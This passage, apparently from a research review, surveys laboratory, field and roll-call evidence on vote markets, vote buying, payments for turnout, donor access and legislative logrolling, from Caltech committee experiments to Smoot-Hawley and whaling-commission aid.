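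The theory also predicts that one of the two people with the highest values will end every round with a majority of the votes. This happened in 62.5% of rounds with five participants, rising to 80% in the last five rounds of the sessions. With nine participants, it happened in only 10% of rounds, rising to 20% in the last five. Participants in the larger groups made more trades than predicted, 5.4 per round instead of 4, but spread the votes over more people. A buyer in these groups needed four extra votes for a majority, compared with two in groups of five, and prices were still too high.

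How the market compared with majority rule depended on the values of the people who weren't expected to buy. In two of the sets of values used with five participants, the two highest were 753 and 501 points. In theory, the person with 753 would control the result two thirds of the time and the person with 501 the rest. Whoever has control gains half their value compared with a coin toss, so the average gain is 335 points in both sets. Majority rule gives each of the five people their preferred outcome 68.75% of the time, so its gain depends on the other three people's values as well.

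| Other three values | Predicted gain from the market | Gain from majority rule |
|---|---|---|
| 31, 125 and 282 | 335 | 317 |
| 177, 298 and 404 | 335 | 400 |

The experiment broadly confirmed this pattern. The market did significantly worse than majority rule in all four cases where the other values were fairly high. In the four cases where most of those values were low, the market did slightly better, but the difference was statistically significant in only one. In half of the eight cases, participants earned more than the theory predicted because one person gained control less often than expected.

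### Open markets, leaders and shared power

Participants in that experiment didn't know who was on which side. Casella, Palfrey and Turban (2012), in *Vote Trading With and Without Party Leaders*, studied committees in which everyone knew that three people were on one side and two on the other. Each person had a value between 1 and 100 points, with every number equally likely. In six sessions with 85 participants, participants had three minutes to bid for one another's votes. In four sessions with 44 participants, two people bargained as leaders of the two sides, one with three votes and the other with two. Every session lasted 25 rounds.

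| | Open market | Two leaders |
|---|---|---|
| How often the minority has more at stake | 22.5% | 50% |
| How often the minority should win, in theory | 52.5% | 25% |
| Share of the highest possible payoff without trading | 95% | 75% |
| Share of the highest possible payoff with trading, in theory | 84.2% | 94% |

In theory, the minority's leader offers only half of what winning is worth to them, so the leaders miss some deals that would benefit both. If winning is worth 60 points to the minority's leader and 40 to the majority's, the minority's leader offers 30 and the majority's leader refuses, although both would have gained from a price of 50.

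Casella and colleagues based their main results on the last 15 rounds, when participants had some experience. In every open-market session, the minority won more often than it would have if the side with more at stake always won, and the group earned less than it would have without trading. In every session with leaders, the minority won less often than that benchmark, but the group earned more than without trading. When the minority's leader had more at stake, the leaders made a deal 57% of the time, slightly more than the predicted 50%. Only 4 of their 91 deals gave the decision to the side with less at stake.

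The design exaggerates how much leaders help. Each leader had a single value between 1 and 100 points, so the minority had more at stake half the time and majority rule did badly. But three people usually have more at stake than two. If each leader's value had been the sum of the individual values on that side, the theory predicts that trading would have raised the group's payoff only from 95% to 96.5% of the maximum. The main case for party leaders is therefore that they do less harm than an open market, at least when neither side cares more on average.

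Bargaining should work best when the leaders have equal numbers of votes and a coin toss settles ties, because neither leader starts out in control. In theory, the leader with more at stake always buys the other's vote. In six sessions of this kind, with 68 participants, that leader bought the vote in 66% of the later rounds. When the leaders did trade, the one with more at stake was the buyer 84% of the time.

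Sharing power in proportion to votes might also make an open market less harmful. Tsakas and colleagues compared vote trading under power-sharing and majority rule. Buyers offered money and sellers offered votes, and the amounts on each side determined the price. Trading raised welfare under power-sharing, but it could lower welfare under majority rule, especially when participants had similar amounts at stake. According to Casella and Macé, some participants lost in the long run even under power-sharing, contrary to the theory, which predicts that nobody should expect to lose.

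### Trading votes for votes

Casella and colleagues cite an experiment by McKelvey and Ordeshook (1980) in which participants bargained face to face and sometimes made harmful trades like those in Riker and Brams's example.

Casella and Palfrey later tested their theory of logrolling on 85 students in committees of five. Participants could see one another's values. A participant could offer a vote on one issue for a vote on another, and had to confirm the deal after seeing who had accepted it and how it would change the result. Trading stayed open for two or three minutes, plus 10 seconds for every completed trade. Most participants played three rounds with two issues and ten rounds with three issues.

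The table shows the values for the committees with two issues. A plus sign means the voter wanted the proposal to pass. Voters earned the number of points shown if they got their way on a proposal and nothing if they didn't.

| Proposal | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +49 | −29 | −29 | +12 | −12 |
| B | +12 | −12 | −49 | +29 | +49 |

Without trading, A fails and B passes, both by three votes to two, and the committee earns 160 points. The theory then predicts two trades:

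1. Voter 1 gives voter 3 a vote on B in return for a vote on A. Now A passes and B fails. Voter 1 goes from 12 points to 49 and voter 3 from 29 to 49, but the committee's total falls to 122.
2. Voters 2 and 4 have each dropped from 29 points to 12. Voter 2 gives voter 4 a vote on B in return for a vote on A, which restores the original result and the total of 160.

A distribution of votes is stable when no pair of voters can gain from another trade. The committees in the experiment reached a stable distribution in 76% of rounds with two issues and 64% of rounds with three, or just over two thirds of all rounds. Some would have done so by luck, since even a random trade can leave a committee with no profitable trades. But when Casella and Palfrey simulated random trading, the simulated committees ended up further from stability than the real ones.

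The theory also predicted who would gain votes on each issue and who would give them up. All 29 predictions were right on average, but the shifts were smaller than expected. Participants who were predicted to end up with no votes on an issue kept 0.56 votes on average.

The individual trades fit the theory less well. Only 17% to 26%, depending on the set of values, immediately benefited both partners, compared with 1% to 3% under random trading. More than 40% changed neither partner's payoff. Many participants collected extra votes on the issue they cared about most even when those votes made no difference to the result, perhaps as a precaution against later trades. But they didn't seem to plan far ahead, since only 4% to 6% of trades left both partners better off after all the later trades.

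This experiment can't show whether logrolling helps when a minority cares more than the majority. In all three sets of values, the side with more votes on each issue also had more points at stake, so majority rule without trading already gave the highest possible point total. The most common result was the one the committee would have reached without trades. A fairer test of Buchanan and Tullock's argument would include a case like the three projects worth 5 to their backers, where trading can make everyone better off.

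The computer also enforced every trade. In contrast, participants in experiments by Fischbacher and Schudy (2014, 2020), which Casella and Macé describe, voted on one issue after another and could only hope that others would return a favour. They cooperated to some extent, but early issues passed more often than later ones, probably because people whose own issue had already passed had less to gain from helping others. Participants who controlled the agenda took advantage of this by putting their own issues first.

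### Quadratic voting and storable votes

Casella and Macé report that groups in Goeree and Zhang's experiment earned significantly more under quadratic voting than under majority rule. Most of the gain went to participants with moderate stakes, who benefited from how the rule redistributes payments. Once participants had enough experience, each group chose between the two rules, and 90% chose quadratic voting.

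This is good evidence that people can learn to use the rule and be happy with it in a small group. But if the refunds were part of its appeal, the rule may be less popular in a large electorate, where the theory predicts that payments and refunds will be close to zero. The experiment also could not show whether people would object to differences in wealth, because there were none among the participants.

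In theory, participants should have bought votes in proportion to their stakes. But those with moderate stakes bought too many and those with extreme stakes bought too few, apparently because they focused more on the cost of votes than on the chance of changing the result. These mistakes bring quadratic voting closer to majority rule. For example, someone with 90 points at stake should buy nine times as many votes as someone with 10. If the first person buys 6 votes instead of 9 and the second buys 2 instead of 1, the first has only three times as much influence instead of nine.

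Storable votes also seem to work when voters don't play perfectly. In *An experimental study of storable votes*, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006) tested the rule for committees that make a series of yes-or-no decisions. In their later paper on vote markets, Casella and colleagues report that welfare in this and similar experiments came very close to the prediction, even though participants didn't always follow the predicted strategy. Voters can benefit without getting the numbers exactly right. If the best plan is to cast three votes on the most important decision, a voter who casts two still has more influence there than on a decision where they cast one.

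### From five voters to millions

The small sums in these experiments are less of a problem than they might seem. Participants in the Caltech vote market earned about a dollar per round. If the other four members of a committee are equally likely to be on either side, they split evenly 37.5% of the time, leaving the fifth to decide. So a vote was worth tens of cents to its holder, far more than the tenth of a cent that a vote in a national election is worth to someone with 10,000 dollars at stake. People may therefore have a reason to think carefully about a vote in the laboratory that they lack in an election.

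Participants could also learn from one round to the next. Prices in the vote market took many rounds to fall, and experienced buyers were more likely to gain control. National elections happen every few years, and a voter almost never finds out what difference one more vote would have made.

It isn't clear how the results would change with a much larger group. In theory, a vote market does worse relative to majority rule as the number of voters grows, but the experiment with nine traders fit the theory less well than the one with five. One person rarely managed to buy four votes in two minutes, so one person seems unlikely to buy half a million. A party or a company might manage it, but in these experiments voters could only trade with each other.

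None of these experiments tests the worry that rich people would buy up poor people's votes. In the Caltech market, the experimenters lent all participants 10,000 points, ten times the highest value they could be assigned, and participants rarely ran short of money. The highest bidders therefore bid more because of their assigned values or attitudes to risk, not because they were richer.

The experimenters also chose how much each participant valued winning, and the comparison between markets and majority rule depends heavily on that choice. In both market experiments, the two sides cared equally on average. Neither experiment shows what would happen if a minority cared ten times as much as the majority, as in the 51 to 49 vote, or how common such cases are in real politics.

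Finally, participants had no reason to think that selling a vote was wrong, and sellers couldn't cheat, because the computer transferred every vote and cast it on the buyer's behalf. Real voters may refuse to sell at any price, or take the money and vote as they like.

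## Field experiments on paying voters and on donors' access

The secret ballot lets a voter take money from one candidate and vote for another. Researchers can't bribe people at random to measure the money's effect, because that would be a crime in most countries. Several have instead studied campaigns against vote buying that reached randomly chosen places or people. If a campaign that tells people to ignore gifts changes how they vote, the gifts were probably influencing them.

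### Leaflets in São Tomé and Príncipe

The economist Pedro Vicente ran one of these experiments during the July 2006 presidential election in São Tomé and Príncipe, a small West African island state (Vicente 2007, a draft of *Is Vote Buying Effective?*). He picked 50 of the country's 149 census areas at random, then 40 of those 50 to receive a campaign sponsored by the National Electoral Commission. Campaigners delivered about 10,000 leaflets, roughly one per household, explaining that vote buying was illegal. They also told people that accepting a gift mattered less than letting it affect their vote. The team interviewed 1,034 people both before and after the election.

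People who have just read such a leaflet may tell interviewers what they think the interviewers want to hear. To check for this, the team handed over the leaflet before asking about vote buying in the parliamentary election four months earlier, which the campaign could not have affected. People with and without the leaflet gave similar answers, according to Green's *Brief 20*, a summary for the research network EGAP.

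The published article, Vicente's *Is Vote Buying Effective?* (2014), concludes that the campaign made money less influential, lowered turnout and helped the incumbent. Green puts the fall in turnout at 3 to 6 percentage points, and both the incumbent's gain and the opposition's loss at nearly 4 points. Offers of money also became rarer and smaller, as Vicente reports in the International Growth Centre's *Is vote-buying always bad for development?*

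Without the campaign, vote buying apparently raised turnout and won votes for the challenger, Patrice Trovoada. He had entered the race only weeks before election day and had to buy votes late, while the incumbent had been in office for five years. Candidates may be paying some people who already favor them just to turn out. Trovoada lost by 60.6% to 38.8%, so a shift of 4 points could not have decided the election.

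Only ten areas went without the campaign, which makes the estimates uncertain. The shift towards the incumbent is clearest in people's answers to interviewers. In the 2007 draft, official polling station results moved the same way, but the change had borderline statistical significance. A leaflet about illegal practices could also discourage people from voting even if nobody had offered them anything.

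### "Eat widely, vote wisely" in Uganda

A much larger campaign against vote buying in Uganda hurt incumbents instead. *Eat Widely, Vote Wisely* (Blattman, Larreguy and colleagues, 2024) studied it during the general election of February 2016. The researchers sampled 918 parishes, usually of 3 to 10 villages each, and randomly assigned about two thirds of them to receive the campaign in at least some villages. In the three weeks before the vote, local activists handed out leaflets, held three meetings in each village and invited villagers to pass a resolution against vote buying. They followed up with posters and automated phone calls. After the election, the researchers surveyed 28,454 voters.

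Most villages that passed a resolution chose a weaker version than the organisers wanted. Two thirds of the resolutions were to "eat widely, but vote wisely", meaning to take the gifts and vote for whomever they liked. In parishes without the campaign, 12% of people said they had accepted cash from one candidate and voted for another. The campaign raised that share by 1.3 percentage points in the villages it reached.

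Incumbents bought about as many votes as they would have without the campaign, and challengers bought more. People in the targeted villages were about 10% more likely to receive a gift from a challenger, and the average value of challengers' gifts rose by about 20%. Interviews with 438 brokers, the local agents who hand out the gifts, suggest that challengers bought more votes because their brokers saw an opportunity in villages that incumbents had dominated. The interviews also suggest that incumbents' brokers had a reason to downplay the campaign, because their candidates might otherwise have moved the money elsewhere.

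Blattman and colleagues estimate that a campaign reaching every voter in a parish would cut the incumbent president's vote share by 3.2 percentage points and that of incumbent members of parliament by 4.2 points. Few parishes came close to full coverage, since on average only about half of a parish's voters lived in areas where the activists could work. If we compare official results at the polling stations that received the campaign with those in parishes without the campaign, the incumbents' loss is less than half as large and could be due to chance. By the 2021 election, the effect on the president's vote had disappeared. At the end of the first school year after the 2016 election, primary schools near the targeted polling stations scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on tests. Blattman and colleagues think politicians worked harder after facing stronger competition.

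The Ugandan and São Toméan results are compatible because in both countries the campaigns against vote buying hurt the side that depended more on gifts. In São Tomé, the challenger relied on late vote buying. In Uganda, incumbents did most of the buying, and in parishes without the campaign, 28% of people had received cash from an incumbent and 15% from a challenger. Turnout also fits this account, as it fell in São Tomé, where buying became rarer, and rose in Uganda, where challengers bought more votes, according to Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation that carried out the Ugandan survey.

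Still, the Ugandan experiment can't isolate the effect of money, because challengers also campaigned harder on policy and voters felt less close to the incumbents' parties. Some purchases also didn't depend on trusting the voter. Of the brokers interviewed, 28% said they had cast the ballot themselves for people who had taken a gift and then pretended to be illiterate so that the broker could join them in the booth.

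### Promises not to sell in the Philippines

In *Temptation in Vote-Selling* (2017), Hicken, Leider and colleagues worked with individual voters, so the candidates had little reason to change their behaviour. Before the May 2013 local elections in Sorsogon City, they asked 883 voters to rate the candidates and showed them all a short video against vote selling. They then asked a third to promise not to take money from any candidate, and another third to promise to vote according to their conscience if they did take money. The rest made no promise.

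After the election, the researchers asked people how they had voted. They counted people as having switched if they had voted for someone other than their original favourite. In the council race, where each voter could choose four candidates, they counted even one choice from outside the voter's top four as a switch.

| Share who switched | No promise | Promise to refuse money | Promise to vote by conscience |
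|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor or vice-mayor | 26.4% | 27.1% | 33.7% |
| City council | 47.1% | 38.4% | 47.7% |
| Any of these races | 57.4% | 50.4% | 61.8% |

People also switch for reasons other than money, such as learning something new about a candidate, but those should be equally common in all three groups. After adjusting for small differences between the groups, Hicken and colleagues estimate that asking people to promise to refuse money cut switching in the council race by 10.9 percentage points. Only 51% of those asked made the promise. If asking affected only the people who promised, it cut switching among them by about 21 points.

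Council candidates typically paid 20 to 100 pesos, then worth about 50 cents to 2.50 dollars. This suggests that even small gifts change votes despite the secret ballot. Candidates for mayor and vice-mayor typically paid 250 to 500 pesos, and the promise had almost no effect on switching in those races. This difference makes it less likely that people were just hiding broken promises from the interviewers, since they would have had at least as much reason to hide them in the more important races.

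The promise to vote by conscience did not reduce vote-selling in any race. Hicken and colleagues suggest that people who made it felt safe accepting money but underestimated how obliged they would feel in the voting booth. They came up with this explanation after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test. In São Tomé and Uganda, a similar message did seem to reduce the effect of gifts on votes, possibly because whole communities heard it, whereas each person in Sorsogon City made a private promise on a tablet.

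When candidates know about an information campaign in advance, their reaction may matter more than the voters'. In another Philippine experiment, described in *Buying Informed Voters*, Cruz, Keefer and Labonne told people about development funds available to their town, with the candidates' full knowledge. The information threatened incumbent mayors' support, and they bought more votes in the places that received it. Other campaigns have worked as intended. Blattman and colleagues cite a radio campaign in India that reduced support for vote-buying candidates, and public meetings about policy in Benin after which people reported less vote buying. The finding that money influences some voters has held up in several countries, but attempts to reduce vote buying have had mixed results.

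### What people want for giving up a vote

These gifts are worth far more than a purely self-interested voter would require. Such a voter might sell a vote in a national election for a tenth of a cent, and even a council candidate's 20 pesos is hundreds of times that amount, though a single vote is more likely to decide a city election.

To find out how much people would want for their vote, researchers have to make them a real offer. In *Do people care about democracy?*, Güth and Weck-Hannemann (1997) gave participants the chance to sell their right to vote in the German parliamentary election of 16 October 1994, using a procedure that rewards people for stating their true price. In the usual version, each person names the lowest sum they would accept, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is at least as high as that sum, the person sells at the drawn price,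 and otherwise there is no sale. Someone who would accept 10 marks gains nothing by asking for 50, because asking for more can't raise the payment and may lose the sale.

Tontrup and Morton (2015), in *The Value of the Right to Vote*, also offered people money for their voting rights in a real election. More of them refused to sell than later voted, so some must have turned down money for a right they then didn't use. The sense of duty in Riker and Ordeshook's formula can't easily explain this, because people satisfy that duty only by voting.

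Tontrup and Morton also found that people were more willing to accept money for not voting than for giving up the right to vote. For a self-interested voter the two deals are almost the same, since they don't vote in either case. Tontrup and Morton conclude that people value their status as voters, whether or not they vote. But some people may have refused to give up the right because they wanted to be able to change their minds, or because they didn't want the experimenters to see them sell it.

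Hypothetical offers give similar results, and many people accept once the price is high enough. In a 2007 survey published by New York University's student newspaper, about 20% of students said they would give up their vote in the next presidential election for an iPod touch, which then cost about 300 dollars. Two thirds said they would do it for free tuition, and half said they would give up the right to vote forever for a million dollars. The students did not have to act on their answers, and those at one expensive university are an unusual group, but most of them rejected the iPod, which was worth hundreds of thousands of times the self-interested price.

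People also value votes that have no civic meaning. In a laboratory experiment in *Why Votes Have a Value*, participants paid extra for the right to take part in a shareholder vote, even though one more vote had a negligible effect on their earnings. They stopped paying extra when the vote had no material consequences for them. This suggests that people enjoy belonging to a group that decides something consequential, which would also make them reluctant to sell their votes.

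A voter who refuses to sell the right to vote might still accept a candidate's gift. Voters who accept gifts in Uganda or the Philippines keep their ballots and may still vote however they like, so the candidate is paying for goodwill and a better chance of support. In a legal vote market, the seller would give up the vote completely.

### Paying people to turn out

An experimenter can also pay people for voting without asking whom they support. The political scientist Victoria Shineman described one such experiment in *Incentivizing participation would increase voter turnout and political information* (The Monkey Cage, 2012). She surveyed 349 people before and after San Francisco's 2011 municipal election. A random half received a prepaid $25 card that worked only if they voted. She concluded that the payment increased turnout and knowledge of politics, and she published the full study in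 2018.

The size of the payment seems to matter. Before a municipal election in California, Costas Panagopoulos (2013) mailed voters offers of 2 to 25 dollars for voting. Turnout rose among people offered the larger sums, but 2 dollars made little difference.

The gain in knowledge is the more surprising of Shineman's results, because a purely self-interested voter would take the money and stay ignorant. Tontrup and Morton found the same pattern in a second experiment, in which they gave people an incentive to vote and tested their knowledge of the parties' positions before and after the election. People who would not have voted without the incentive learned more. Their paper *Abstinence is Not Indifference* reports higher participation and better informed voters in another field experiment, which made it easier to vote for the student parliament at the University of Münster. In all three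 experiments, people who expected to vote apparently wanted to do it well.

Payment may also change who votes. La Raja and Schaffner (2022), in *A cash lottery increases voter turnout*, offered lottery prizes to undergraduates during a student government election at a large American public university. Turnout rose significantly, and the effect appeared especially strong among students from poorer backgrounds. We would expect this if the burden of voting, and not just a lack of interest, keeps some poorer people away. The result also weakens the idea that turnout measures how strongly people feel about the outcome.

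These elections normally attract few voters, so turnout has a lot of room to rise. Financial incentives can have much smaller effects across a whole country. Peru fines people who don't vote, and a reform lowered the fine by different amounts in different districts. The research blog GlobalDev reports that a cut of 10 soles, about 3 dollars, reduced turnout by only 0.5 percentage points. An earlier field experiment, in which campaigners went door to door to tell people about the new fine, found a much larger effect. A visit draws attention to the money, whereas many people may never notice a change in the law.

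### Better meetings for donors

Money also goes to politicians, and its effects on them are hard to measure. Donors tend to support politicians who already agree with them, so a correlation between donations and a politician's behaviour doesn't show that one caused the other. Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, avoided this problem by changing only what politicians knew about the people who wanted to meet them.

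The political organisation CREDO asked 191 congressional offices to meet some of its members who lived in the district. All the attendees had donated to campaigns, but CREDO mentioned this only to some offices, chosen at random. According to a news report quoted on Election Law Blog, 2.4% of the offices that thought the attendees were ordinary constituents made the member of Congress or the chief of staff available, compared with 12.5% of those that knew they were donors. If other senior staff are also counted, attendees identified as donors got meetings with senior people between three and four times as often.

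The random assignment makes this strong evidence that knowing about donations affects access. The size of the advantage is less certain, because the difference between 2.4% and 12.5% is based on only about a dozen meetings. Large donors might gain more, since the attendees were not rich or well known to the offices, as Kalla and Broockman point out in a brief for the Scholars Strategy Network.

The experiment does not show why donors got better access. In an interview quoted in ThinkProgress' *Campaign donations buy politicians, according to science*, Kalla and Broockman say that officials may want to keep potential donors happy, or may expect them to be better informed or more likely to vote. The experiment also measured only who attended the meetings, not what the politicians did afterwards. Even so, members of Congress have limited time, and donors who get some of it have a chance to persuade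 them, which most constituents don't have.

The advantage may not extend to every part of government. Other researchers sent freedom of information requests to municipalities in California, Texas, Florida, New York and Pennsylvania, and found no evidence that donors had better access. This is a much weaker test of political influence, because the law requires officials to answer such requests, and answering one doesn't take up much of a senior politician's time.

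### What campaign money does to voters

Much of the money donors give pays for attempts to persuade voters, and the experimental evidence on these attempts is less alarming. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Kalla and Broockman combined 40 existing field experiments with nine new ones, covering methods such as canvassing, phone calls and mail in American elections. Their best estimate of the average effect on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero.

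Kalla and Broockman found two main exceptions. Contact could change people's minds months before a general election, but the effect faded by election day. It could also work when a candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign had worked hard to find the voters who would care about it. Persuasion was more effective in primaries and referendums, where voters can't simply follow their party.

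Later studies of advertising have also found small effects. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 political advertisements, most of them from the 2016 presidential campaign, in survey experiments. On average, an advertisement changed people's voting intentions by less than one percentage point, even though they were asked soon after seeing it.

Aggarwal and colleagues (2023) studied real turnout in an experiment with two million voters in five closely contested states. Before the 2020 election, an organisation spent 8.9 million dollars on eight months of online advertising against Donald Trump. The advertisements had no detectable effect on overall turnout. They seem to have raised it by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Joe Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump, although the second figure could easily be due to chance.

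Effects this small could still decide a very close election. The experiments measure the effect of adding one campaign's messages to everything else voters see, which usually includes the other side's advertising. They can't show what would happen if only one candidate had money, or how much the need to raise money determines who runs for office.

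## Records of vote trading by legislators and by ordinary voters

Legislators who trade votes have good reason to keep quiet about it, since voters may not forgive them for backing a bill they think is bad. No legislature keeps a register of trades, so researchers start from roll calls, the public lists of who voted yes and no. They predict each vote from the member's party, ideology and constituency, then look for patterns in the votes they failed to predict.

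A surprising vote can have several causes. A senator from an oil state might support a duty on imported sugar because of a vote trade, because they favor tariffs in general, or because party leaders insisted. The studies differ mainly in how they try to tell these causes apart.

### The Smoot-Hawley tariff

The Tariff Act of 1930, usually known as Smoot-Hawley, raised American duties on many imports. Senator Reed Smoot came from Utah, where farmers grew sugar beet. Carolina Journal's *Dispelling Smoot-Hawley's myths* quotes the economist Douglas Irwin's account of how Smoot got nine senators to change their votes on the sugar duty. In return, lumber, oil, cement and glass were also to get more protection, but oil stayed duty-free in the final act.

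Irwin and Kroszner (1996), in *Log-Rolling and Economic Interests in the Passage of the Smoot-Hawley Tariff*, looked for such deals in the Senate's votes on specific goods. They used a logit model, which estimates the probability that a senator votes yes from facts about that senator. A trade is a likely explanation if senators from oil and lumber states support a sugar duty more than their own states' interests would suggest, and sugar-state senators support duties on oil and lumber. They found coalitions of this kind among senators whose states had otherwise unrelated interests, and concluded that these coalitions had succeeded in raising tariffs.

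Other researchers saw the tariff as a party matter, and the final votes support them. The Senate passed the bill 44 to 42, largely on party lines. Irwin and Kroszner reply that the final vote doesn't show the trading that went into the bill. The few exceptions to party discipline fit their view. According to the economic historian O'Brien, 15 House Democrats voted for the final bill, and 10 of them were from Louisiana or Florida, where sugar or citrus growers gained significant new protection. By then these Democrats didn't need anyone's promise, because the bill already contained what they wanted.

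Eichengreen (1986) argues in *The Political Economy of the Smoot-Hawley Tariff* that the Depression hit producers unevenly and so created a new protectionist coalition. Senators from struggling states could have supported one another's duties out of shared hardship, without trading votes. Shared hardship doesn't easily explain why nine of them switched their votes on sugar, though, since their states' economies would have changed little between the two votes.

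### Farm votes and old school friends

Suppose the members of Congress who support peanut subsidies more than predicted also support sugar subsidies more than predicted. They may have made a deal, or they may all like farm subsidies for reasons the data don't capture. Stratmann (1992), in *The Effects of Logrolling on Congressional Voting*, tried to separate these explanations with a model that allows for both, and found trading coalitions on some votes but not on others.

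*Vote trading on farm legislation in the U.S. House* examined bills from 1985 and 1986 and found an active coalition between representatives of tobacco, sugar, peanut and dairy farmers and representatives of the poor. Wheat, rice and cotton farmers took part much less, and feed grain growers not at all. A general liking for farm subsidies would not produce this division. Stratmann (1995), in *Logrolling in the U.S. Congress*, found widespread deals among supporters of farm, urban and labour subsidies. The Democratic Party helped its members make these deals, much as the leaders did in the laboratory.

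Cohen and Malloy, in *Friends in High Places* (2014), looked at friendships that senators had formed long before they reached the Senate. They collected the votes of 209 senators from 1989 to 2008 and recorded who had attended the same university. They also searched the text of each bill for words linked to particular industries. If no public company in an affected industry was based in a senator's state, they counted the bill as irrelevant to that senator.

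One of their examples is a 2001 spending bill for energy and water projects. Phil Gramm, a Republican from Texas, supported it, as one would expect given his state's large energy industry. Zell Miller, a Democrat from Georgia, also voted for it, although most Democrats and Georgia's other senator voted against it. Gramm and Miller had both studied at the University of Georgia. The example is weaker than it looks because Miller often sided with Republicans and endorsed George W. Bush in 2004.

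The overall pattern is more convincing. Cohen and Malloy allowed for how the senator's party and the other senator from the same state voted on each bill. Senators still tended to vote with colleagues who had attended the same university, especially when the vote was close and the bill was irrelevant to their own state. They followed colleagues whose states the bill affected and were not influenced by the others, which a tendency for people from the same university to think alike would not explain alone. Among the colleagues with a stake in the bill, a one standard deviation increase in the share voting yes raised a senator's own chance of voting yes by about 5 percentage points.

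This is good evidence that senators do favours for people they know, but it shows only half of a trade, because Cohen and Malloy did not match each favour with one given in return. Some senators may instead have trusted a friend who knew more about the bill.

Battaglini, Leone Sciabolazza and Patacchini (2023), in *Logrolling in Congress*, found the same tendency in the House of Representatives from 2005 to 2015. They compared different votes on the same bill, so a shared opinion of the bill as a whole can't explain the result. School contacts had about 55 times as much effect on votes that mattered to neither the member's party nor the member's own agenda as on votes that mattered to both. The ratio is so large mainly because the effect on votes that mattered to both was almost zero.

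Members who were more involved in these exchanges did not get more of their own legislation through Congress, but they were more likely to be promoted, for example to a powerful committee or a party leadership post. This was true whether they gave or received support. Battaglini and colleagues suggest that members use such votes to show loyalty, although ambitious people may also be better at keeping up with old contacts. If the loyalty explanation is right, legislators may advance their careers through these votes without gaining anything for their constituents.

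### Searching for trades by computer

These studies require researchers to know which interests or friendships to look for. *Revealing the Anatomy of Vote Trading* (Guerrero and Matter, 2016) develops a method that needs less background knowledge and applies it to more than 9 million votes cast in Congress over 40 years.

1. They placed each member on a left-right scale using votes with a wide margin, where there is little reason to trade.
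2. They used the scale to predict votes decided by a margin of five or fewer, where a trade is most valuable.
3. When a member voted yes after the model had predicted a no, they treated it as a possible favour to the bill's sponsors and co-sponsors.
4. They looked for pairs of members who had done each other such favours, and compared the result with simulations in which members departed from the predictions at random.

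Their logrolling index is

ℓ = (t − t₀) / (1 − t₀)

where t is the estimated share of possible favours that were traded and t₀ is the average share in the simulations. If t is 30% and t₀ is 20%, the index is 0.125. Anything above zero means that members returned favours more often than chance would predict.

The index was positive in both chambers and higher in the Senate, where six-year terms give senators longer to build trust. Many of the apparent trades crossed party lines. In the most recent congresses, trading fell sharply within and between parties.

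Guerrero and Matter acknowledge that they can't tell whether any particular pair traded. The simulations also assume that members depart from the predictions independently. But two rural members from opposite parties might both like farm bills, sponsor them and vote for each other's without making a deal. A left-right scale wouldn't capture their shared interest, and the method would count them as traders.

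### Who pays for a trade

In the Smoot-Hawley deals, sugar and lumber producers gained while buyers paid more. The farm coalition passed part of the cost to taxpayers and shoppers. Poor families who benefited from food aid were on the winning side, but they also faced higher prices for milk and sugar.

This evidence doesn't show whether the trades raised or lowered total welfare. Roll calls record how legislators voted but not how much was at stake for the people affected, so Ann and Ben's deal would produce the same record whether it helped or hurt the group. Researchers would have to work out what each law was worth to everyone it affected, compared with what Congress would have passed instead.

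The size of the loss is uncertain even for Smoot-Hawley, the best-known harmful vote trade. A review published by the Cato Institute reports Irwin's estimate that the tariff reduced imports by about 0.2% of GDP. That suggests a fairly small direct cost, but it excludes the American exports lost when other countries retaliated.

### Whaling votes and foreign aid

Payments are easier to see when they take the form of foreign aid. The International Whaling Commission gives every member country one vote, whatever its size. Japan wants to allow more whaling, while the United States, Britain and France oppose it. By 2005, 25 of the commission's aid-receiving members, or about 65% of them, were voting with Japan, including landlocked Mongolia.

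Dippel (2015), in *Foreign aid and voting in international organizations*, tracked aid before and after countries joined Japan's side. Japanese aid rose by about 9 dollars per person after one year and by another 9 dollars the year after, then stayed at that level. For a country of 100,000 people, the total increase is 1.8 million dollars a year. Japanese aid changed only after countries had joined, which suggests it was a reward. Aid from the United States, Britain and France fell by a similar amount, but it had started falling earlier, so some countries may have turned to Japan because they were already losing other aid.

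Japan denied buying votes. In Scoop's *False Vote Buying Allegations* (2002), its alternate commissioner pointed out that India, which opposed whaling, received 187 times as much Japanese aid as St Vincent and the Grenadines, which supported it. But India had about 10,000 times as many people, so St Vincent received roughly 50 times as much aid per person as India. The comparison also can't show whether aid changed when a country's vote changed, which Dippel measured.

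### Trades as a way to cooperate

Bargaining may still be better than deadlock. Guerrero and Matter point to the 2013 government shutdown, which happened because Congress failed to agree on spending and cost the United States an estimated 0.3% or more of that quarter's GDP. Any deal to reopen the government would have had to give something to people who disliked other parts of it.

The European Union depends on such deals too. Most of its laws need approval from both the Council of Ministers, which represents national governments, and the elected European Parliament. Kardasheva (2013), in *Package deals in EU legislative politics*, studied 1,465 proposals completed between 1999 and 2007. Governments used package deals to keep control of the money and pass laws on time, and Parliament gained a say in some of the EU's most expensive policies. Kardasheva explains in a post for the LSE (2013)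 that these deals are informal and can break down if one side has to deliver first.

Aksoy (2012), in *Institutional Arrangements and Logrolling*, found that EU governments changed their positions less often when a law needed unanimous support than when it needed only a majority. A government that can be outvoted has more reason to give way on one issue in return for help on another.

In the United States, party leaders have often won support for national bills with earmarks, money set aside for particular local projects. In *Greasing the Wheels* (2004), the political scientist Diana Evans found that members who received projects in highway bills were more likely to vote with the leaders who had provided them. Cohen and Malloy estimate that states received about 16.5% more earmark money if one of their senators sat on the Appropriations Committee. A one standard deviation increase in a senator's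 school contacts on the committee was associated with about 4% more, though this estimate is less certain.

Congress gave up earmarks in 2011 after scandals and complaints about waste. If members had relied on earmarks to make deals, cooperation should have become harder. Guerrero and Matter's index falls around this time, but polarisation was also rising, and the Tea Party movement had split the Republicans. Members also still sought local benefits after the ban. Russell Mills and Nicole Kalaf-Hughes described in 2015 how members wrote directly to government agencies to ask for them, a practice known as letter-marking.

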